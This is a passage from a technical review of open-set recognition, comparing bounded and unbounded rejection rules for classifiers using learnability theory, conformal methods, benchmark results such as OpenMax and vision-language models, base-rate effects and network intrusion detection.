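| known inputs fill a convex shape and have a density | accept the convex hull of the training examples | no |

The second row describes a bounded rule that rejects all unknown inputs. It accepts only inputs in a finite union of balls, and no unknown input can lie in any of them. Coverage approaches 100% as the training set grows.

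However, the developer has to know $\tau$, the minimum gap between the known classes and any other class that will ever appear, and cannot learn it from the training data. Fang and colleagues give handwritten digits and photographs of textures as a pair with a clear gap, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two similar sets of small photographs, as a pair that may have none. The rule may also need too many examples to be practical. Covering a ball of radius $2\tau$ in 100 dimensions takes at least $2^{100}$ balls of radius $\tau$, or about $10^{30}$. Fewer are enough if the known inputs lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions.

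The third row replaces the gap with a limit on how quickly a density can change. Suppose there is one feature, and the density of unknown inputs changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. That density is zero at every training example, because the classes don't overlap, so it is at most $t$ at distance $t$. An interval of radius $r$ around a training example therefore contains at most

$$2\int_0^r t\,dt=r^2$$

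of the unknown inputs. With 100 training examples and $r=0.01$, the system accepts at most 1% of them. With 10,000 examples and $r=0.001$ the limit is still 1%, but the intervals can cover ten times the total length. Coverage can therefore grow without letting in more unknowns. The assumption excludes an unknown class concentrated in a narrow spike, like the wolves around (4.5, 0.5).

A limit on the density itself would also connect volume with probability. If the density of unknown inputs can't exceed 20 anywhere, a part of open space with volume 0.001 contains at most 2% of them. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable under such a limit if the space also has finite total size, at least one available rule makes no errors, and the set of rules is not too flexible.

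If the region of known inputs is convex, a system that accepts only the convex hull of its training examples rejects every unknown input, but it may also reject nearly every new known input. This happens when nearly all the known inputs lie on a circle, because the hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners. If the known inputs have a density, the hull eventually covers most of them as the sample grows. With many features this can take an enormous number of examples, because almost all new points fall outside the hull of a moderate sample.

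Fang, Lu and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (2021). They proved that, under certain assumptions, the estimation error with $n$ training examples falls at a rate close to $1/\sqrt n$, about as fast as in ordinary classification. Their method generates artificial points over the feature space, estimates how densely the known classes occupy each area, and trains the classifier to treat the nearly empty areas as unknown.

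This bound relies heavily on the assumptions that some available rule separates known from unknown inputs perfectly across the whole space, and that unknown inputs appear only where the artificial distribution can also produce points. The number of examples needed may also depend on the classes, whereas the 2022 definition requires one rate for all of them. Zhen Fang is the first author of both papers, and the later one calls the assumptions of the earlier one "very strong and unpractical". In practice, with 100 features, artificial points spread evenly over a wide ball would almost never land near the known classes, so they would be little help in deciding where to draw the border.

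### Perfect density models

Another approach is to model the density of known inputs and reject inputs where it is low. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no detection method can guarantee better-than-chance results without assumptions about the unknown inputs. This limit applies even when the modeled density is exact. If the unknown inputs have the same distribution as the known ones, every score has an AUROC of 0.5. If they are distributed like the half of known inputs that score as most familiar, the AUROC is 0.25.

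Density can also be high where known inputs are very rare. In the example with 100 features, the density of dogs is highest at the centre of the bell curve, where it is about $5\times10^{21}$ times the density 10 units away. But almost no dogs lie within 5 units of the centre, because that region has so little volume. A density threshold that accepts most dogs would also accept an unknown class at the centre. A rule could instead accept only the shell that contains most of the dogs, which researchers call the typical set, but an unknown class could lie there too.

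Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures of trained density models mainly to errors in the estimated density. As Fang and colleagues summarize the argument, very small errors can cause a failure even when the classes don't overlap.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) raise a different objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. The density at a point depends on the coordinates used to describe the input. Suppose a single feature $x$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is 0.399 at $x=0$ and 0.004 at $x=3$, so the second input looks unusual. We can replace $x$ with the share of known inputs with a lower value, which is 0.5 for the first input and 0.9987 for the second. This new feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 at both points. A density threshold must now treat the two inputs alike, although the change of coordinates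 lost no information.

The ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor. A system could therefore compare the density of known inputs with that of unknown ones, but the developer would have to assume a distribution for the unknown inputs.

### Controlling false alarms

A developer can guarantee a minimum coverage without assuming anything about unknown classes. Conformal methods do this with known examples held out from training. Suppose there are 99 such examples. The system scores each one, with higher scores meaning "more unknown", and rejects a new input if its score is above the 95th-lowest of these scores.

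If the new input comes from the same distribution as the 99 examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The system rejects it only if it takes one of the top five, so the chance of rejecting a known input is at most 5%. This rate is an average over possible sets of 99 examples, so a particular set can give a somewhat higher or lower rate. It is also an average over classes, so if frogs make up 5% of known inputs, a system could reject every frog and still meet the guarantee. The developer can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each class.

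The argument works for any score, including softmax confidence, so we can't use it to tell whether the accepted region is bounded. It requires new known inputs to resemble the held-out ones. If the held-out inputs were all daytime photographs, the system may reject far more than 5% of dogs photographed at night.

The guarantee covers only known inputs. If raccoons receive the same range of scores as dogs, the system accepts about 95% of the raccoons.

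### Limiting missed unknowns

To limit the share of unknown inputs that a system accepts, the developer needs some information about those inputs. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses a second, unlabelled dataset that mixes known and unknown inputs. Its motivating example is a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples. A new sample contains some species that the classifier has never seen, and biologists may have a reasonable estimate of what proportion of the sample they make up.

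Let $F_0(t)$ be the share of known inputs with a score of at most $t$, and let $F_m(t)$ and $F_a(t)$ be the corresponding shares for the mixed data and for the unknown inputs. If a share $\alpha$ of the mixed data is unknown, then $F_m=(1-\alpha)F_0+\alpha F_a$, and therefore

$$F_a(t)=\frac{F_m(t)-(1-\alpha)F_0(t)}{\alpha}.$$

The developer knows or can estimate every quantity on the right-hand side. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, and 90% of the known inputs and 81.5% of the mixed ones score at most $t$. Then $F_a(t)$ is $(0.815-0.81)/0.1=0.05$. A system that rejects everything above $t$ would reject 95% of the unknown inputs and 10% of the known ones, even though nobody has labelled any unknown insects.

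The division by $\alpha$ magnifies errors. If the estimate for the mixed data were 82.5% instead of 81.5%, the estimated share of missed unknowns would be 15% instead of 5%. This is why the guarantee needs a lot of data. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of missed unknowns exceeds its target by at most $\epsilon$ if each dataset has more than

$$\frac12\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

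examples. With $\delta=\epsilon=0.05$, this is about 7,900 examples when half the mixed data is unknown, 315,000 when a tenth is, and 35 million when a hundredth is. In tests on artificial data with up to 10,000 examples per dataset, the method often missed its target when the dataset and the unknown share were small. It generally met the target when both were larger.

An upper limit on $\alpha$ can replace the exact value if unknown inputs tend to score at least as high as known ones. In the insect example, a limit of 0.2 would raise the estimate of missed unknowns at the same threshold from 5% to 47.5%. The method would then choose a stricter threshold, which still protects against missed unknowns but rejects more known insects.

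The guarantee holds however poor the score is, but a poor score reduces coverage. If known and unknown insects had the same distribution of scores, rejecting 95% of the unknown ones would mean rejecting 95% of the known ones too.

Liu and colleagues also assume that future unknown inputs come from the same distribution as those in the mixed data. Under this assumption, the share of unknown inputs can change, but the mix of species among them must stay the same. If a new species arrives after the developer sets the threshold and its scores resemble those of a known insect, the system can accept nearly all of its members.

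## Do bounded rules detect unknown classes better in tests?

In published tests, rules that bound the accepted region do not consistently detect unknown classes better than rules that leave it unbounded. Few of these tests isolate the effect of the bound, because the systems they compare usually also differ in training, features or classifier. The best-known result in favour of bounding comes from OpenMax, which rejects inputs whose logits lie far from the class means.

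### OpenMax on ImageNet

Bendale and Boult gave 80,000 images to AlexNet, a network trained to recognize the 1,000 classes of ImageNet 2012. Of these, 50,000 came from the known classes and 15,000 from 360 classes that appeared in ImageNet 2010 but not in 2012. The other 15,000 were artificial fooling images.

Out of 80,000 images, OpenMax handled 3,450 more correctly than softmax with its best confidence threshold (4.3% of all images) and 9,847 more than the unmodified network (12.3%).

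Accuracy is a poor measure for such a test. AlexNet correctly labels about 57.1% of the known images, so without a reject output it gets about 28,550 of the 80,000 right, or 36%. A system that rejected every image would get 30,000 right, or 37.5%. Bendale and Boult therefore prefer the F-measure,

$$F=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

In their count, $TP$ is the number of known images given the right label, $FP$ is the number of known images the system gets wrong, and $FN$ is the number of unknown-class and fooling images it accepts. Most researchers would call an accepted unknown a false positive, but the two errors have equal weight in the formula. Rejecting everything now scores zero. The unmodified network scores about 0.53 by this formula, and OpenMax reached 0.595.

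Bendale and Boult also trained a 1-vs-set machine on the network's logits. This classifier accepts an unbounded slab for each class, and its F-measure was only 0.407. The missing bound cannot be the main reason for the low score, because a network that never rejects anything scores higher. An F-measure of 0.407 means that the machine correctly labelled at most about 20,400 of the 50,000 known images, and fewer if it rejected any of the 30,000 unknown and fooling images.

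Another result in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of the bound. The main experiment measured distance from the class means with a combination of Euclidean and cosine distance, but Bendale and Boult also tried each distance alone. Cosine distance alone cannot bound the accepted region, and they acknowledge that it may not restrict open space. With cosine distance alone, OpenMax did only marginally worse than with the combination and still did better than softmax. Most of OpenMax's advantage in this test therefore seems to come from comparing the whole pattern of logits with the pattern typical of a class, which does not require a bound.

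The gains of 4.3% and 12.3% don't show how much OpenMax helped with photographs of unknown classes alone, because they also include results on the fooling images. Those images make up half of the inputs that the system should reject, and they were optimized for high confidence, which is what a softmax threshold checks.

### Support vector machines on 22 datasets

Mendes Júnior and colleagues compared nine classifiers, eight of them based on support vector machines (SVMs) or close relatives. Five guarantee that the region they accept is bounded: the group's own open-set SVM, the Extreme Value Machine, the W-SVM, and two systems that train a separate one-class model for each class. The four that do not guarantee this are the ordinary SVM with a radial kernel, the PI-SVM, the 1-vs-set machine, and a method that moves the ordinary SVM's boundary towards the positive class.

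The 22 datasets include handwritten digits, sign language, network intrusions and photographs. In each run, Mendes Júnior and colleagues chose 3, 6, 9 or 12 classes at random as the known ones and used the rest as unknown classes in the test. They repeated this ten times for each number of known classes, giving every method the same training examples.

They used six performance measures, including the harmonic mean of accuracy on known inputs and accuracy on unknown inputs. A system that gets 90% of known inputs and 30% of unknown inputs right has an ordinary average of 60% but a harmonic mean of 45%. A system that rejects everything has an ordinary average of 50% and a harmonic mean of zero.

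The open-set machine ranked first on most of the six measures. The Extreme Value Machine followed closely, as one would expect if the bound mattered, but so did the PI-SVM, which has no guaranteed bound.

The PI-SVM's result is weaker evidence against bounding than it looks, because many of the PI-SVMs may have had bounded regions too. A PI-SVM's accepted region is unbounded only when the bias of the underlying machine falls in the range of scores used to fit its Weibull distribution, and 98.5% of ordinary one-against-all machines on these datasets had a negative bias. The experiment doesn't compare regions that were actually bounded with regions that were not, but it suggests that guaranteeing a bounded region added little when training usually produced one anyway.

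Some of the features also made the task easier than it would be in practice. The networks that computed the MNIST and CIFAR-10 features had trained on all ten classes, including those the test treated as unknown. Mendes Júnior and colleagues avoided this on ImageNet by testing on 360 classes the network had not seen.

### Training on background examples

Dhamija and colleagues beat OpenMax with a method whose accepted region is formally unbounded. They train a network on known classes and background examples, but they don't give the background an output of its own. Their entropic open-set loss keeps the usual loss for known examples and replaces it, for a background example $x$, with

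$$-\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log S_c(x),$$

where $S_c(x)$ is the softmax probability of class $c$ and $C$ is the number of known classes. This loss is lowest when all the classes are equally likely. With four classes it is 1.39 if each has a probability of 25%, and 3.46 if one has 97% and the others 1% each.

A second loss, called objectosphere, also controls the length of the feature vector $F(x)$. It adds

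$$\lambda\max(\xi-\lVert F(x)\rVert,\,0)^2\ \text{ for a known example,}\qquad \lambda\lVert F(x)\rVert^2\ \text{ for a background example.}$$

Training therefore pushes the feature vectors of known examples to a length of at least $\xi$ and those of background examples towards the origin, where a last layer without biases gives every class the same probability. The system then thresholds the softmax confidence, sometimes after multiplying it by the length of the feature vector. Both scores tend to be higher for inputs far from the origin, so the raccoon at (8, 1) in the four-animal example would get a higher familiarity score than the dog in the training set.

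The table shows the share of known inputs that each system classified correctly when its threshold let through 1% of the unknown ones. The first three rows use a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as background. The last two use a larger network that recognizes the CIFAR-10 classes, with half of the CIFAR-100 classes as background.

| Unknown inputs | Softmax | Background class | Entropic open-set | Objectosphere |
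|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | 8% | 75% | 96% | 97% |
| NotMNIST characters | 50% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| Small photographs | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| House numbers | 46% | 48% | 43% | 51% |
| Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 36% |

Multiplying the objectosphere network's confidence by the feature length raised the last two results to 55% and 43%. The new losses helped most on the digits. On house numbers, the entropic loss alone did worse than ordinary softmax.

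Dhamija and colleagues report that their method did significantly better than OpenMax on the digit network. However, OpenMax doesn't train on background examples, and the table shows that even an ordinary background class can help a great deal. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence that good background examples help. Training the digit network with photographs as background did not teach it to reject letters, but training with letters did help it reject photographs.

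Their measurements of feature length may explain why the unbounded region did so little harm. In the digit network trained with ordinary softmax, feature vectors had an average length of 95 for known digits and 32 for unknown characters. The new losses increased the ratio between these lengths, with averages of 50 and 1.5 under the entropic loss. An outer bound rejects points farther from the origin than the known classes, but most of these unknown inputs were closer to it.

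### Accuracy on the known classes

Vaze and colleagues asked whether a good ordinary classifier could detect unknown classes as well as specialized methods do. They first trained a plain network, with softmax confidence as its score, and two versions of ARPL, which extends the reciprocal-point method of Chen and colleagues, on the standard small-image benchmarks. Across methods and datasets, accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with the AUROC for detecting unknown ones.

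Part of this correlation probably reflects differences in difficulty between the datasets. MNIST digits are easy both to classify and to tell from unseen digits, while TinyImageNet photographs are hard in both respects. Pooling results from the two datasets would produce a correlation even if better classification did not improve detection.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the known classes fixed. Vaze and colleagues tested networks of many designs, all trained to recognize the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, on two sets of unknown classes. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones. Within one family of networks, the ResNets, it was at least 0.99 for both sets. One exception to the trend was a vision transformer that had seen some of the "unknown" classes in an earlier stage of training.

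They explain the link through calibration. A perfectly calibrated classifier is right on 70% of the inputs it classifies with 70% confidence. Training on unlimited data with the usual loss would produce such a classifier, so a more accurate network is probably closer to this ideal, and its low confidence is a better warning. But calibration concerns only inputs from the known classes, so it cannot be used to predict how confident the network will be about an input from an unknown class, such as a raccoon.

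Vaze and colleagues then improved the plain network with longer training, stronger image augmentation, a better learning-rate schedule and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the right label. They also replaced softmax confidence with the largest logit, because softmax discards much of the information in the feature vector's length. The table gives the mean AUROC over the six standard benchmarks, calculated from their results.

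| Training and score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, as reported in earlier work | 0.790 |
| Softmax confidence, improved training | 0.928 |
| Largest logit, improved training | 0.946 |
| ARPL with generated unknown examples, improved training | 0.945 |

Better training raised the mean by about 14 points, and the change of score added less than two.

None of these scores bounds the accepted region. ARPL scores an input by its greatest distance from any reciprocal point, so an input far enough away in any direction is accepted as known. OpenHybrid, which estimates the density of known features, is the closest to a bounded rule in the comparison, since a density threshold usually bounds the accepted region. Its published results were better than the largest logit's on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and worse on the other four benchmarks.

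Vaze and colleagues considered the choice of unknown classes in the standard benchmarks too loose, so they built harder benchmarks. For birds, they used 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, to sort unknown species by how closely they resembled the 100 known species. Using the largest logit as the score gave an AUROC of 0.883 on the easy species and 0.793 on the harder ones. For aircraft models the figures were 0.907 and 0.823, and for ImageNet they were 0.787 and 0.728. By comparison, increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 percentage points.

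### Vision-language models and finite lists of labels

A vision-language model learns from images and accompanying text to place both in a shared feature space. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph's feature vector with the vector of each label in a list and returns the most similar label. A user can change the list without retraining the model, and the training data may contain almost every kind of object, so the problem of unknown classes might seem to disappear.

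A vision-language model that must choose from a list of labels has the same problem as a closed classifier. If the labels are dog, cat, frog and bird, it has to give one of those four answers for a raccoon, even if it was trained on thousands of captioned images of raccoons. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) therefore redefine an unknown class as one missing from the list, whatever the training data contained. Adding "raccoon" to the list gives the model a correct answer for raccoons, but not for horses.

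Bounded regions are no help here. Cosine similarity compares only directions, and the labels divide all the directions among themselves.

Miller and colleagues tested six such classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They ran each image twice, first with all 1,000 labels and then with the correct label removed, so every answer in the second run was wrong. A good score would separate these errors from the correct answers in the first run. With the better scores, when the threshold kept 95% of the correct answers, only about 46% to 58% of all accepted answers were correct. At that threshold, CLIP with softmax confidence accepted about 34,000 of the 50,000 wrong answers. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers correct kept at most 11.1% of the correct answers.

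A threshold on an image's similarity to its best label detected unknown classes less well than a threshold on softmax confidence, which depends on how far that similarity exceeds those of the other labels. CLIP's AUROC was 0.722 for cosine similarity and 0.797 for softmax confidence, and the four other models that allowed the comparison also did better with softmax confidence. These similarities are between images and phrases, so the result may not hold for distances between images.

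To give the classifiers a way to reject, Miller and colleagues added labels that stood for no class. They used random strings such as "braxl" and random vectors with the same mean and spread as the vectors of the real labels, rather than the word "other". The system rejected an image if its closest match was one of the added labels.

| Model | Added to the list | Wrong answers not rejected | Accuracy on known classes |
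|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | nothing | 50,000 | 62.1% |
| CLIP | 2,500 random words | 35,092 | 57.3% |
| ImageBind | nothing | 50,000 | 76.8% |
| ImageBind | 2,500 random words | 22,872 | 68.4% |
| CoCa | nothing | 50,000 | 63.4% |
| CoCa | 2,500 random vectors | 49,866 | 63.4% |
| SigLIP | nothing | 50,000 | 75.7% |
| SigLIP | 2,500 random vectors | 2,258 | 21.1% |

Random words more than halved ImageBind's errors but also removed about 4,200 correct answers. Random vectors barely helped CoCa and made SigLIP reject most of what it should have recognized. For some models, the added labels mainly removed low-confidence errors, which a confidence threshold would have caught anyway.

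Seven object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them, gave similarly mixed results. Most had a built-in label for everything else, such as "background" in ViLD. ViLD still produced nearly 1.5 million wrong detections on 4,952 images, although many had low scores. Adding 100 random vectors to another detector, Detic, removed all its errors but also cut its correct detections from 14,670 to 371.

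A longer list of real labels did not help either. When Miller and colleagues added nouns related to the ImageNet classes, accuracy on known classes and detection of unknown ones both fell. Adding labels leaves fewer objects without a name, but it also gives the classifier more wrong labels to choose from when an object does have one.

These results cover models available by early 2024, and newer models may separate right from wrong answers better. Among the six classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to detect missing labels better, consistent with the correlation Vaze and colleagues found. The detectors showed no clear link between accuracy and detection of missing labels. A more accurate model would still need a rejection rule, because choosing the best match from a finite list always produces a match.

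### Two studies from 2026

Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) compare several scores on the same network in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*. The scores give both bounded and unbounded rules, though the study did not set out to test boundedness. Thresholds on Mahalanobis distance, or on Euclidean distance to the nearest training examples, bound the accepted region in feature space. Thresholds on energy, the largest logit or softmax confidence usually leave it unbounded.

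The data are 15-second recordings of brain activity during epileptic seizures, from 206 people. Four common seizure types served as known classes and four rare ones as unknown. In each round, Bakhtiarvand and colleagues also left one common type out of training as a second kind of unknown. The table gives the mean AUROC for five of their seven scores.

| Score | Usually bounded? | Rare types | Common type left out |
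|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | yes | 0.662 | 0.544 |
| Nearest neighbours | yes | 0.634 | 0.561 |
| Energy | no | 0.642 | 0.583 |
| Largest logit | no | 0.626 | 0.581 |
| Softmax confidence | no | 0.551 | 0.568 |

Mahalanobis distance did best on the rare types and worst on the common ones. The two remaining scores, GHOST and COSTARR, combine logits with other information from the network and fell between the extremes on both tests. The differences among the leading scores were about as large as the variation between random seeds, so Bakhtiarvand and colleagues do not claim a reliable ranking.

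All the scores performed poorly in absolute terms. At a threshold that kept 95% of the network's accuracy on known types, Mahalanobis distance accepted 76% of the recordings of rare types, and softmax confidence accepted 87%. The network correctly labelled only 55% to 74% of the known recordings, depending on which type was left out, so its features may have contained too little useful information for any score to perform well.

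An unbounded score can outperform a bounded one by a much larger margin on photographs, as the largest logit did against Mahalanobis distance in Dietterich and Guyer's tests on CIFAR-10. Together with the seizure results, this suggests that which score does better depends on the data and the network, and that boundedness is a poor predictor.

In face and speaker recognition, the standard rule is already bounded. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) describes the standard system as one that compares an input with a stored prototype of each known class and accepts it if the highest cosine similarity is above a threshold. The prototypes and inputs are vectors of length one, so the accepted region is a set of caps on a sphere. The study uses this rule on all nine of its image, audio and text benchmarks,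 and compares ways of estimating which of the rule's decisions are likely to be wrong.

Erlygin and colleagues also point to a drawback of rejecting inputs for being far from the known classes. A damaged photograph of an enrolled person can land far from every prototype. The system then rejects the person with high confidence, even though the distance reflects the poor quality of the photograph.

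### Why the benchmarks barely test the unbounded region

The argument against closed classifiers and confidence thresholds concerns points arbitrarily far from the training data. But in nearly all these tests, the unknown inputs are ordinary images or recordings of things that resemble the known classes. A dataset's curators collected examples of the known and unknown classes in the same way, and the experimenters then decided which classes to call unknown.

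In the test by Miller and colleagues, the known and unknown images are the same 50,000 photographs. Only the list of labels changes, so the unknown images cannot be farther out than the known ones. For their harder benchmarks, Vaze and colleagues deliberately chose unknown classes close to the known ones, to separate new classes from changes in lighting or image style. This is sensible for that purpose, but it makes these benchmarks even less informative about distant inputs.

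Two rules that differ only in whether they accept or reject inputs beyond a certain distance get the same test results if no test input lies that far out. The main test inputs that do lie far out are the fooling images in the OpenMax experiment, whose logits are far from the class means. But too few systems have been tested on those images to show whether bounding helps in general.

### A test at increasing distance

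A better test would measure the share of inputs that each rule accepts at increasing distances in feature space. The four-animal example shows what the results might look like. Its training photographs lie 4 units from the origin. One rule accepts inputs with a softmax confidence of at least 0.9, and the other accepts inputs within 3.5 units of a training photograph. The table gives the share of all directions that each rule accepts.

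| Distance from the origin | Confidence at least 0.9 | Within 3.5 of a training photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 48% | 100% |
| 8 | 75% | 0% |
| 80 | 98% | 0% |
| 800 | 99.8% | 0% |

If all the unknown inputs lay 2 units from the origin, the unbounded rule would reject them all and the bounded rule would accept them all. If they lay 8 or more units away, the unbounded rule would accept them all and the bounded rule would reject them all. In the digit network of Dhamija and colleagues, unknown characters had feature vectors about a third as long as those of known digits, so they fall in the part of the table where the unbounded rule does well. With a smaller radius of 1.5, the bounded rule would also reject everything at distance 2, but it would accept fewer new dogs.

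The two rules in the table differ in more than their bounds, so a careful experiment would change whether the region is bounded and as little else as possible. One suitable pair is OpenMax with Euclidean distance and OpenMax with cosine distance, provided the logits meet the conditions that give the Euclidean version a bounded region. Another is a radial-kernel machine before and after a small change that turns its bias from positive to negative. The thresholds should give both versions the same coverage, because otherwise the stricter one will reject more unknown inputs regardless of the shape of its region.

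Feeding artificial feature vectors to the last layer would show the shape of the accepted region, but not whether real inputs can reach its distant parts. Testing that would require searching for images within the permitted range of pixel values whose features lie as far out as possible. Hein and colleagues and Kristiadi and colleagues came close to such a test when they scaled up noise images, but they measured confidence and did not compare open set rules at equal coverage. If a search found no permitted image beyond a certain distance, the accepted region beyond it would make no difference to that system. If it found many, the experimenter could count how many each rule accepts.

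## How far can a deployed system rely on unknowns being flagged?

How many unknown inputs get through in use, and how many of the flagged inputs are really unknown, both depend on how common unknown inputs are. An operator therefore can't predict either number only from the share of unknown inputs that the system rejects in a test.

Suppose a system accepts 95% of known inputs and rejects 90% of unknown ones. It receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are unknown. The system rejects 90 of the 100 unknown inputs, but also 495 of the 9,900 known ones. It therefore flags 585 inputs, and only about 15% of them are unknown. The other 10 unknowns are among the 9,415 inputs it accepts, so about one in 940 accepted inputs is unknown.

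In general, let $\alpha$ be the share of inputs that are unknown, $c$ the coverage and $d$ the share of unknowns that the system rejects. The unknown share is then

$$\frac{\alpha d}{\alpha d+(1-\alpha)(1-c)}\ \text{ of flagged inputs}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\alpha(1-d)}{\alpha(1-d)+(1-\alpha)c}\ \text{ of accepted ones.}$$

The table keeps the same coverage and rejection rate and changes only how many of the 10,000 inputs are unknown.

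| Unknown inputs | Flagged | Unknown share of flagged | Unknowns accepted | Unknown share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 509 | 1.8% | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 585 | 15% | 10 | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1,350 | 67% | 100 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 95% | 500 | 9.5% |

Tests often use a mix close to the one in the last row. For example, *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) combines equal numbers of unknown attacks and other samples. Coverage and the rejection rate from such a test can still hold on a network where unknown attacks are rare, but the share of flags that are correct can't.

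The F-measure has the same problem. *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025) leaves one malware family out of training at a time. The best F-measure was 0.95 for a family with 925 unknown and 478 known samples, and 0.66 for a family with 132 unknown and 636 known. If unknown samples count as the positives, a detector with the rates above would score 0.93 on the first mix and 0.84 on the second, so the mix may explain part of the drop. It can't explain every poor result, because a family in a second group had 3,218 unknown samples and an F-measure of only 0.51.

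### What does a clean test prove?

Suppose a system rejects all 3,000 unknown inputs in a test. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the inputs are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. That chance falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.1%, so the test puts the miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. For $n$ inputs without a miss, the limit is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

The inputs have to be independent. If the 3,000 inputs are video frames of ten raccoons, and the system treats all the frames of one raccoon alike, the test contains only ten independent results and the limit is 26%.

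The limit also applies only to unknowns drawn in the same way as those in the test. In *From Flows to Functions*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2025) describe a system that identifies devices such as cameras and printers from the network services they use. They trained it on 13 types of device and tested it on 22 others. It rejected ten of the new types more than 99% of the time and another three more than half the time, but accepted the remaining nine at least half the time. A test on only the ten types it rejected most reliably would have shown almost no errors, and more recordings of those ten would not have revealed the problem.

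If future classes resemble a random draw from the same pool as the tested ones, the number of classes tested matters as well as the number of inputs. A system that handles 30 randomly chosen unknown classes well could still fail on up to 9.5% of the classes in the pool, at the same confidence level.

### Inputs chosen by an opponent

An average miss rate is useful when unknown inputs aren't chosen to fool the classifier, as when a raccoon appears in front of a system trained to recognize dogs. But an opponent can search for an unknown input that the system accepts and then reuse it. That opponent could succeed every time, even if the system missed only 0.1% of unknowns in a test. Neither the average miss rate nor the limit from a clean test therefore limits how often an opponent can succeed.

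Without an opponent, a distant part of the accepted open space does no harm if ordinary inputs never land there. An opponent can use any part that a permitted input can reach, however small or remote. Hein and colleagues' network accepted all of their altered noise images, which shows that an average over ordinary noise reveals little about what an opponent can reach.

A bounded rule rejects inputs far from the known classes, so an opponent can't use them. The opponent can still use inputs in the accepted space around those classes, and can still change an input in ways the features don't capture.

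The error that helps an opponent depends on the application. An intruder wants a detector to accept an attack as normal traffic, but a wanted person wants a watchlist system to reject them as unknown. Shrinking the accepted region makes it harder for the intruder to be accepted and easier for the wanted person to be rejected.

### Network intrusion and malware

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why operators rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions despite years of research on it. They argued that these methods are better at recognizing activity similar to their training data than at finding new attacks. Errors are also unusually harmful, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a single missed attack can do serious damage.

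In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on about 1.8 million flows (records of network connections). They left two kinds of attack, Heartbleed and SQL injection, out of training to stand in for unknown ones. Their own method, CLAD, maps each flow to a point on a sphere. Training gathers normal traffic around one centre and pushes known attacks to the opposite side. The system flags any flow whose cosine distance from the centre exceeds a threshold.

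The table gives the share of normal traffic each detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the attack. The ordinary network learned to separate normal traffic from known attacks. The autoencoder, DAE-LR, trained only on normal traffic and flags flows it reconstructs badly.

| Detector | Heartbleed | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.4% | 0.55% |
| Autoencoder | 0.08% | 34% |
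| CLAD | 0.73% | 0.33% |

The ordinary network detected one unknown attack well but failed on the other, Heartbleed. Its AUROC for Heartbleed was 0.07, so it usually rated Heartbleed as more normal than normal traffic. The autoencoder was weak on the first attack instead. CLAD did well on both, but its false-alarm rate of 0.73% would produce about 7,300 false alarms per million normal flows. If 100 Heartbleed flows were mixed in, only 1.3% of alarms would be real.

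A deployed system might not reproduce these results, because the comparison uses the unknown attack itself to set the threshold. Wilkie and colleagues didn't calibrate a threshold for deployment. They suggest that an operator use a separate set of normal traffic to set one that gives an acceptable false alarm rate. The share of new attacks caught at that threshold could be higher or lower than 95%. Some attack classes are also very small, and a detector that caught all 11 samples in the smallest class could still have a true miss rate as high as 24%.

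In another experiment, Wilkie and colleagues measured where unknown attacks landed on the sphere. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average distance from the centre was 0.004 for normal traffic, 0.043 for unknown attacks and 1.92 for known attacks. A distance of 0.043 corresponds to an angle of only 17 degrees, although they describe the unknown attacks as lying at right angles to the centre, which would be a distance of 1. A threshold halfway between normal traffic and known attacks would have accepted practically all of the unknown ones. Every region on a sphere is bounded, so rejecting the unknown attacks depended on how tightly the accepted region fitted normal traffic.

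A second version of the detector names the type of attack. It scored 0.974 for separating unknown attacks from known traffic, against 0.720 for OpenMax, with almost the same accuracy on known classes. Neither version was tested against an opponent who adapts to the detector.

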